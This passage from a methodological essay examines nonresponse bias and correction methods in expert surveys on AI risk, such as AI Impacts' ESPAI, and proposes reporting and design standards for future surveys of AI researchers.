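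Grace and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents, which gives them the material for demographic weights, but their published results are unweighted. Weighting would probably change little. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more. A weighted average always lies between the averages of its groups, so splitting the sample at 20 years and weighting the two parts could not bring the overall share below 48%, even if nearly all the nonrespondents had that much experience.

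### How other fields deal with nonresponse

A recent survey of scientists applied such weights, which ESPAI did not. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from their own papers. Of those invited, 6,749 took part, about one for every 18 preprints.

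Bao and colleagues found no evidence that respondents and nonrespondents differed systematically on any recorded trait. The distribution of respondents across 117 subtopics closely matched the distribution of papers, with a correlation of 0.98. When the team weighted the answers by inverse response propensity, the main results kept the same direction and a similar size.

This is good evidence that no particular field or career stage produced the results. But weighting was unlikely to change them, because the weights are nearly equal when the recorded traits do not predict who responds. Scientists who distrust AI may have ignored an invitation to rate its ideas, and their distrust might not be related to their field or career stage.

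The weighted results also describe relationships, such as senior scientists being less willing than junior ones to pursue AI-generated hypotheses. If respondents of every age were over-enthusiastic by the same amount, the difference between senior and junior scientists would still be correct, although average enthusiasm would be too high. ESPAI's best-known results are medians and shares, which this kind of uniform bias can distort.

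Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey-based papers that five leading economics journals published between 2015 and August 2020. Nearly half did not discuss nonresponse bias. Of the papers whose authors had collected their own data, 47% compared respondents with a reference population and 16% used weights. ESPAI's comparison with nonrespondents is good practice by that standard, but its 85% nonresponse rate is close to the highest in the review, 87%.

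### Selection models

Weighting cannot correct for people who respond because of their opinions. Selection models, which the economist James Heckman and others developed in the 1970s, attempt to do so. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup*, use a version for yes-or-no answers that has two parts:

a person responds if Zα + u ≥ 0

a person holds the opinion if Xβ + ε ≥ 0

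Z and X are known traits, α and β are their effects, and u and ε stand for everything else about the person. The model assumes that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, adjusting for the known traits is enough. If ρ is positive, people who hold the opinion are more likely to respond than their known traits predict, and the published share is too high.

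Estimating ρ is hard when the data include opinions only for respondents. If the model uses the same traits to predict who responds and what they think, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed bell curve. A more reliable estimate needs something that affects whether people respond but not what they think. Payment can do this if the surveyors choose at random whom to offer it.

Suppose a team offers $50 to a random half of its list. Without the offer, 10% respond, and their average estimate of extinction risk is 17%. With the offer, 20% respond, and the average is 16.2%. The two halves hold the same opinions apart from chance, so the less willing researchers, who responded only because of the money, must have given lower answers.

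One way to estimate the average for the whole list is to picture everyone on it ranked from most to least willing to respond. The unpaid respondents are the most willing 10%, so the middle of their group is at the 5th percentile. The middle of the paid group is at the 10th. The average fell by 0.8 points over those five percentiles. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will be another 6.4 points lower at the 50th percentile, the middle of the whole list, which gives an overall average of 9.8%. Under Heckman's assumption of normal distributions, the same data give about 13%.

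The answers don't show which figure is closer to the truth. The straight-line calculation also multiplies any chance error in the 0.8-point difference by eight. Selection models can therefore turn a small, uncertain difference into a large correction.

### Randomised payments in Norway

The Norwegian survey included an experiment of this kind. Statistics Norway gave random groups a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed the questionnaire. Dutz and colleagues combined the groups into three. Participation was 45.7% with no chance of a prize, 47.5% with a low chance (1% or 5%) and 51.6% with a high chance (7% or 10%).

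Randomly varying the payment offered to potential respondents tests for nonresponse bias without outside records. If response were unrelated to people's circumstances, the three groups, each offered a different chance of a prize, should give the same answers apart from random variation. Instead, 7.5% of respondents with no chance of a prize had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with a high chance.

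The same data reveal the average answer of people who took part only because of the prize. With r for the response rate, m for the average answer, and the subscripts 1 and 0 for the groups with and without payment:

average of people the payment brought in = (r₁ × m₁ − r₀ × m₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

Roughly a third of these people had applied for benefits. The extra respondents were therefore very different from the people who needed no incentive.

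Payment also made some results less accurate. Respondents' average earnings before the lockdown were 18% too high in the group with no chance of a prize and 30% too high in the group with a high chance, even though the second group had a higher response rate.

Using the payments to correct the survey made its estimate of employment before the lockdown less accurate. The true figure was 57% and the uncorrected estimate was 65%, but a Heckman model put it at 83% and a linear model at 77%.

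The reminder emails help explain why. The table separates people by what led them to respond.

| Group | Share of those invited | Employed before the lockdown | Monthly earnings before the lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded early, with or without a prize | 38% | 65% | $3,746 |
| Responded early only because of the prize | 5% | 92% | $6,766 |
| Responded only after a late reminder | 7% | 55% | $3,244 |
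| Whole population | – | 57% | $3,096 |

The figures for people who responded because of the prize are very imprecise, but the pattern suggests that some nonrespondents saw the invitation and decided the survey was not worth their time, while others never noticed it. Payments bring in more of the first group, and reminders bring in more of the second. A model that ranks everyone on a single scale of willingness to respond does not distinguish between the two groups.

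Dutz and colleagues therefore built a model that separates noticing the invitation from accepting it. They had to assume that 40% of people never saw an invitation, a figure they chose with advice from the agency's survey staff. They also assumed that noticing the invitation was unrelated to how much payment mattered to a person. The model's ranges contained the true value for five of six outcomes.

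Adding a straight-line assumption to narrow the ranges brought most estimates close to the truth. The model was designed to avoid the known failures of the others, but for earnings before the lockdown it gave $4,171 to $4,376 a month, further from the true $3,096 than the uncorrected estimate of $3,795.

ESPAI's 2023 payment pilot was the right kind of experiment, but it was too small for a strong test. If 150 people in the paid group and 75 in the unpaid group had responded before the team offered payment to everyone, the difference between the groups in the share giving at least a 10% chance would have a margin of error of about 14 points. An earlier study that used payments to test for selection, involving the American teaching programme Teach for America, was also too small. Dutz and colleagues reanalysed it and found that it could detect meaningful differences on only one of the variables.

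Neither Dreksler's team nor the UCL team varied payment, so their surveys do not allow this test.

### Comparing early and late respondents

Researchers who did not randomise payments can still compare people who answered at once with those who needed reminders. If late respondents are less worried than early ones, people who never responded may be less worried still. Harris and colleagues based a formal correction on this idea, fitting a Heckman-type model to the number of requests each person received before responding.

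They applied the correction to a survey that asked students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whether they intended to become entrepreneurs. Among early respondents, 37.4% of men and 16.7% of women said yes. Among late respondents, the figures were 36.3% and 17.9%. Because these answers were so similar, the correction only reduced the overall gap between men and women from 21 percentage points to 19. The corrected gap cannot be checked because there is no record of what the students who did not respond intended.

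The method assumes that neither time nor the reminders change people's answers, and that the normal distribution also describes the nonrespondents. With more than one reminder, Harris and colleagues can partly test this by checking whether the pattern from the first two requests also fits later respondents. Passing the test does not show that the pattern continues among people who never respond.

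In Norway, late respondents would have been a better guide to the true employment rate than payments. Of the people who responded only after the late reminder, 55% had been employed, close to the true figure of 57%. Payments might be the better guide in a survey that most nonrespondents had noticed and rejected.

ESPAI's schedule suits this comparison because the team sent all four reminders within nine days of the main invitation. Few researchers can have changed their minds about AI in so short a time. This matters because Dutz and colleagues warn that assuming stable answers is less attractive for beliefs about the future than for facts about the past.

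Survey software normally records when each answer arrives, so the comparison should need no new data. Grace and colleagues did not include it in their published checks for participation bias. The UCL team also sent reminders, so it could make the same comparison.

The result would be a useful warning sign but a poor basis for a correction, because even the last ESPAI respondents were among the most willing 15% of the researchers contacted. The other 85% may have had different reasons for not responding.

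### Following up a random sample of nonrespondents

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a more direct solution. The surveyors choose some of the nonrespondents at random and put all their effort into getting answers from them, by telephone, in person or with larger payments. Those answers then stand in for all the nonrespondents:

estimate = (n₁ × ȳ₁ + n₂ × ȳ₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

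Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents and nonrespondents, ȳ₁ is the respondents' average, and ȳ₂ is the average in the follow-up sample.

Suppose the ESPAI team had followed up 300 nonrespondents, all of them had answered, and 30% had given at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 40% of the original respondents gave such an answer, the estimate for everyone with a working address would be:

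(2,778 × 40% + 15,681 × 30%) / 18,459 = 31.5%

The margin of error would be about 4.4 points, which is wider than the margin for the original survey alone, but it would cover the uncertainty about nonrespondents that the usual margin leaves out. The method requires only that people be chosen at random and that all of them answer. It doesn't depend on a bell curve or a list of traits.

Getting everyone to answer is difficult. If only 180 of the 300 responded, about 34% of the original list would still be unrepresented. The worst-case range would then be 34 points wide before allowing for chance, which is much better than 85 but still wide. Müller and Bostrom got answers from only three of the 28 nonrespondents they followed up, so this barely reduced the uncertainty.

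An incomplete follow-up can also mislead. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, which runs field experiments on poverty, used to advise that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving it extra weight would reduce bias. In the Norwegian study, the people persuaded by payment to respond resembled the remaining nonrespondents even less than the original respondents did, so giving them extra weight could have increased the error. The lab has since changed its advice, citing that study.

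ESPAI has no follow-up sample of this kind. AI Impacts could still contact some of the 2023 nonrespondents, but their answers now would also reflect three years of rapid progress in AI.

### Missing experts and unstated conditions

None of these corrections can make up for a missing group of experts. A group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the respondents, and engineers who never publish have a zero share of the respondents. The surveyors could give more weight to industry researchers who do publish, but only by assuming that the two groups think alike. Following up with nonrespondents doesn't help, because these engineers never received an invitation.

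The worst-case bounds widen when a survey misses a group of researchers. If the authors ESPAI reached made up only half of all AI researchers, the share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 3% to 95%, instead of from 6% to 91%.

Statistical correction also cannot restore a condition that a headline leaves out. Even if all 18,459 researchers had answered the question about long-run outcomes, the result would still be conditional on HLMI existing. Weighting can only improve the estimate of that conditional probability, and ESPAI did not ask for the other probabilities needed to calculate an overall one.

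The same applies to the effects of wording. A correction for nonresponse might move the forecast dates for both HLMI and full automation of labor, but there is no reason to expect it to close the gap between them.

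## Standards for future expert surveys

A survey team can prevent or record many problems that no statistical correction will fix later. Pollsters and medical researchers have written rules for reporting who answered a survey, and risk analysts have written protocols for questioning experts. None of them had in mind surveys that ask thousands of researchers about unprecedented events, so their standards cover only part of what such surveys need.

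### Reporting who answered

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) does not accept a bare statement that the response rate was 15%. Under AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), researchers must say which of six formulas they used. The formulas differ in whether they count partly completed questionnaires and in how they treat people who may not be eligible. The one that best fits ESPAI is:

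response rate = (C + P) / (C + P + N + e × U)

C and P are the numbers of complete and partial responses, and N is the number of eligible people who did not respond. U is the number of people whose eligibility is unknown, and e is the estimated share of them who are eligible.

A bounced email normally puts someone in U, the group whose eligibility is unknown, because the person may still belong to the population and use another address. ESPAI's 15% leaves out the 1,607 bounced addresses, which amounts to setting e, the share of U assumed to be eligible, at zero and gives the highest of the six rates. But all of these people had published at the chosen venues, so nearly all were eligible. With e at one, the rate is 13.8%. AI Impacts can defend its choice because AAPOR also describes the population of an email survey as the people on the list who have a working address. Readers need to know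 which choice a team made before comparing its rate with another team's.

Researchers must also decide in advance how much of a questionnaire someone has to answer to count as a respondent. In one of AAPOR's examples, answering between 50% and 80% of the questions counts as a partial response, and answering fewer counts as nonresponse. ESPAI counts anyone who answered at least one question. The UCL team's 7.6% includes everyone who started, so it fits none of AAPOR's six response rate formulas unless the people who left had already answered enough to count as partial responses.

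AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows researchers to generalise only as far as their sampling frame and methods warrant. ESPAI's frame supports claims about authors at six venues more directly than claims about AI researchers in general, so the ESPAI 2023 paper's title appropriately refers to "AI authors". The code also prohibits calling AI-generated answers a survey and requires researchers to label such answers as AI-generated.

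AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* list what researchers must publish with their results, including the sponsor, the sampling method, any payment, the weighting and the exact wording of the questions. Researchers must also publish any earlier part of the questionnaire that could have influenced the answers. They must supply counts of what happened to the people they invited within 30 days of a request. AAPOR also expects them to share anonymised data on request, though they may withhold it for up to a year.

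Medical journals have a separate checklist for web surveys, called CHERRIES. In *Improving the Quality of Web Surveys*, Eysenbach (2004) recommends avoiding the term "response rate" and reporting several narrower rates. By his definitions, ESPAI 2023 had a participation rate of 85% (2,778 of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire) and a completion rate of 95%. These rates make the response to an emailed survey look better than it was, because they leave out the 15,189 people with working addresses who never opened the questionnaire.

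Other parts of the CHERRIES checklist suit AI surveys better. Eysenbach wants researchers to publish the invitation, since its wording strongly affects who takes part, and to let respondents decline any question. He also calls the common 70% threshold for response rates, which lilly used to criticize ESPAI, an arbitrary cut-off. *Surveys in clinical research* describes a newer checklist, CROSS, which is meant as an alternative to CHERRIES.

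AAPOR's disclosure list and CHERRIES leave gaps that matter for AI surveys. Neither has an item on registering the analysis, asking respondents how likely a condition is, or repeating the condition with each quoted estimate. They also give no guidance on who counts as an expert on the future of AI.

### Scoring experts on known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model tests whether experts can forecast, which good reporting does not show. It uses seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers know or will soon learn. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains the method. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With ten seed questions, an average of one true value will fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. The chance of three or more falling outside is 7%, of four or more 1%, and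 of five or more 0.2%.

The full score also takes account of where each true value falls. An expert's three numbers create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N seed questions, an observed share sₖ in bin k and an expected share pₖ, the organisers calculate:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. The organisers multiply it by a score that rewards narrow ranges, and use the product to weight the expert's answers to the questions of interest. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

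Suppose a researcher forecasts the dates of 20 AI milestones. If she is well calibrated, about one milestone should arrive before her range begins, nine between its start and her median, nine between her median and its end, and one after it ends. If progress is faster than she expected and the counts are 6, 10, 4 and 0, then T is 17.1 and her accuracy score is about 0.0007.

That score may be unfair, because a single surprise could have brought all the dates forward. The usual calculation assumes that seed questions are independent, as Calleo (2026) shows in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In his simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the answers shared a common cause. In three social science studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11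 to 13 independent ones. If the researcher's 20 milestones carried as much information as 12 independent ones, his simplest correction would raise her score to about 0.016.

Adding more milestones helps only up to a point. By Calleo's formula, if the forecast errors for every pair of milestones had a correlation of at least 0.5, any number of seed questions would be equivalent to at most about seven independent ones.

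*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* says the best seed questions have answers that nobody knows when they are asked but that become known later. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also prefers questions about the future to questions about the past, and notes that each extra question takes up experts' time. ESPAI already includes questions about the future, since each respondent forecast when AI would manage four of 39 tasks. Four is too few to score an individual, because even a well-calibrated person who gives 80% ranges would miss at least two of four about 18% of the time. The forecasts could still show whether respondents as a group expected progress too early or too late.

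Scoring works much less well for extinction, because there is only one outcome and it is unlikely to separate the forecasters. If humanity survives the century, that result favours someone who said 1% over someone who said 5% by only 0.99 to 0.95, or 1.04 to 1. It would take about 73 independent risks of this kind, none of which came true, to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. Seed questions about AI capabilities are an imperfect substitute, since extinction also depends on how governments and companies behave. Colson and Cooke cite Granger Morgan's warning that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. Morgan's 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, likewise separates topics on which experts have a basis for prediction from topics on which nobody does.

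Other protocols rely more on discussion. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make their own estimates, then work with a facilitator to agree on the probabilities that an impartial observer would hold after hearing them all. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts estimate privately, discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the organisers then combine the answers. Experts give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence in the range, so they consider the extremes before settling on a number. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance covers Cooke's method, the Sheffield method and a version of Delphi.

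These protocols would make respondents think harder than ESPAI does. But they are designed for small groups who can spend hours on them, and they don't address what to do when 85% of the people invited don't reply.

### A standard for surveys of AI experts

A standard for AI surveys can take most of its reporting rules from AAPOR. The evidence on nonresponse and unstated conditions supports several further requirements.

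Survey teams should publish one table showing how many people remained at each stage, from the original list to the answers to each question. AAPOR already requires most of these counts, but the table should also give the number of people who saw each question. If AI Impacts had put that number beside the 162 answers on loss of control in its 2022 survey, critics would have had less reason to mistake people who were randomly not shown the question for people who refused to answer it.

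Every estimate should appear with its condition, in headings and summaries as well as in the methods section, because the condition can greatly change the result. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before. When the panel assumed practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the number fell to five.

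If a question asks how likely an outcome is assuming that HLMI will exist, the survey should also ask each respondent how likely HLMI is and how likely the outcome would be without it. Analysts could then calculate each respondent's overall probability for the outcome. The extra questions take time, and some people's answers will contradict one another, so asking some respondents directly for the overall probability would be a useful check.

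Questions about dates need a box for "never", and analysts should treat it as later than any year. Respondents who give probabilities for fixed years should also say how likely the milestone is ever to happen. If that probability is q, and G(t) is the curve for the date assuming it does happen, the forecast becomes:

F(t) = q × G(t)

This curve levels off at q instead of rising to 100%, so the analysis no longer turns doubters into believers.

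A survey's budget should include money to follow up a random sample of nonrespondents. AI Impacts has suggested paying some people much more than $50 to estimate the remaining bias. It pays 2,000 respondents about $100,000 in total. The same money would pay for 1,400 ordinary responses and 150 follow-up responses at $200 each. If all 150 people answered and 30% of them held a given view, the margin of error for everyone invited would be about 6 points. The usual margin for 2,000 answers is 2 points, but it leaves out nonresponse bias.

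Surveys should sample more than one group of experts, such as published authors, staff at leading AI companies and specialists in the effects of technology. Researchers should report each group's results separately, because nobody knows the groups' relative sizes. The main obstacle is that companies do not publish staff lists, so they would have to forward invitations to a random selection of employees and disclose how many they sent.

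The team should register its analysis plan before it sees any answers. The plan should state which question will supply the headline, how the team will treat answers of "never" and how it will combine forecasts, since Adamczewski found that the method of combining them can move dates considerably. Releasing anonymised data lets others test the alternatives, but authors' names are public, so a combination of country, citations and PhD year could identify someone. AAPOR tells researchers to consider what readily available AI tools could reveal, so the team should release such details only in broad categories.

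The table applies these requirements to ESPAI 2023. "Evidence" marks those that follow from the findings on nonresponse, coverage and conditions.

| Requirement | Basis | ESPAI 2023 | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the sampling frame | AAPOR | Disclosed | Authors at six named venues in 2022 |
| Publish the count at every step | AAPOR and evidence | Disclosed | Spread over several documents |
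| Name the response-rate formula | AAPOR | Partly | Summary gives the counting rule but no formula |
| Publish the exact questions | AAPOR | Disclosed | Full questionnaire online |
| Let people decline any question | CHERRIES | Partly | Answer required on long-run outcomes |
| Print conditions beside estimates | Evidence | Partly | In the summary, but not whenever AI Impacts combines the results |
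| Ask how likely the condition is | Evidence | Absent | No question on whether HLMI will ever exist |
| Keep "never" in the analysis | Evidence | Partly | No box for it, and only half could type it |
| Follow up a random sample of nonrespondents | Evidence | Absent | Compared public traits instead |
| Use more than one kind of list | Evidence | Absent | All six venues publish AI research |
| Register the analysis | Evidence | Disclosed | Plan registered in advance |
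| Release anonymised data | AAPOR | Disclosed | Full dataset online |

ESPAI does well on disclosure, and critics who call it opaque are mostly wrong. Its main gaps are in design, and disclosure can't make up for questions left out of the survey.

A headline for the extinction result could read:

> AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey (15% of those invited) gave a median 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

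This sentence describes the question that did not assume HLMI. An editor who has to shorten it should keep "who answered", because those words limit the claim to people whose views the survey recorded. Eysenbach writes, "Every biased sample is an unbiased sample of another target population." A headline based on the long-run outcomes question would also need the words "if machines ever do every task better and more cheaply than people".

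### Vague invitations and informed consent

ESPAI keeps its invitation vague to limit self-selection, which raises a question about consent. AAPOR prohibits false or misleading claims about a study's purpose, but lets researchers withhold information that could bias responses, as long as they tell anyone who asks that they cannot disclose that information. ESPAI's description is true, and respondents can stop at any time.

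However, researchers who agree to answer questions about AI progress have not necessarily agreed to contribute to a headline about extinction. Tim van Erven's regret shows that some respondents dislike the result. Researchers who feel misled may ignore the next invitation, so a tactic that reduces bias in one round could increase it later. Readers can seldom judge this trade-off, since only four of the 100 web surveys examined in *Quality of reporting web-based and non-web-based survey studies* described in detail what participants were told before they consented.

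As a compromise, a survey team could keep the invitation email vague but explain on the opening page that some questions concern human extinction, then count how many people leave there. It could also send a random half of the list an email that mentions extinction and compare the two groups' answers. With ESPAI's numbers, each half would produce about 1,380 respondents, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over 5 percentage points in a view held by 40% of people. Everyone would see the same opening page, so a difference would mostly reflect who chose to open the survey. This would test the main dispute about ESPAI more directly than anything AI Impacts has published.

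### A large mailing or a small panel

The $100,000 that buys 2,000 short responses could instead pay 100 people $1,000 each. These panelists could spend hours on seed questions, discuss their reasons and answer again every few months. Repeated answers from the same people show whether their opinions have changed, whereas a shift between two ESPAI rounds may reflect a change in who responded.

However, a panel of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if the organisers choose its members at random, which most do not. People who agree to months of work are probably more interested in the subject than people who answer a 15-minute survey, and some will drop out. More effort also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating expert judgment as "a low cost alternative to doing the needed science".

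A large mailing is better for finding out what experts in a field believe, and a panel is better for finding out whether they still believe it after thinking more carefully. A team could do both by recruiting its panel at random from the people who answered the mailing. Comparing panel members' original answers with those of the other respondents would then show whether the panel was unusual from the start.

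### Testing the wording or keeping one large sample

AI Impacts learned that naming loss of control doubles the median only because it asked a second version of its extinction question. But with more versions, each gets fewer answers. A survey needs about 1,570 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two of them. ESPAI 2023 had 2,637 usable answers on extinction across three versions, so it could miss a difference of that size. Having several versions also lets campaigners choose which number to quote, and Tristan Harris used the higher one.

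Asking everyone the same question avoids both problems but hides how much the answer depends on the wording. It makes sense to choose in advance which version will supply the headline result and give it to at least half of the respondents, as ESPAI did in 2023 with its broad question. The rest can be used to test changes that might have large effects, since large effects can be detected with far fewer people. The "1 in X" format lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk by nearly six orders of magnitude, so even 100 answers would show whether AI researchers react at all similarly.
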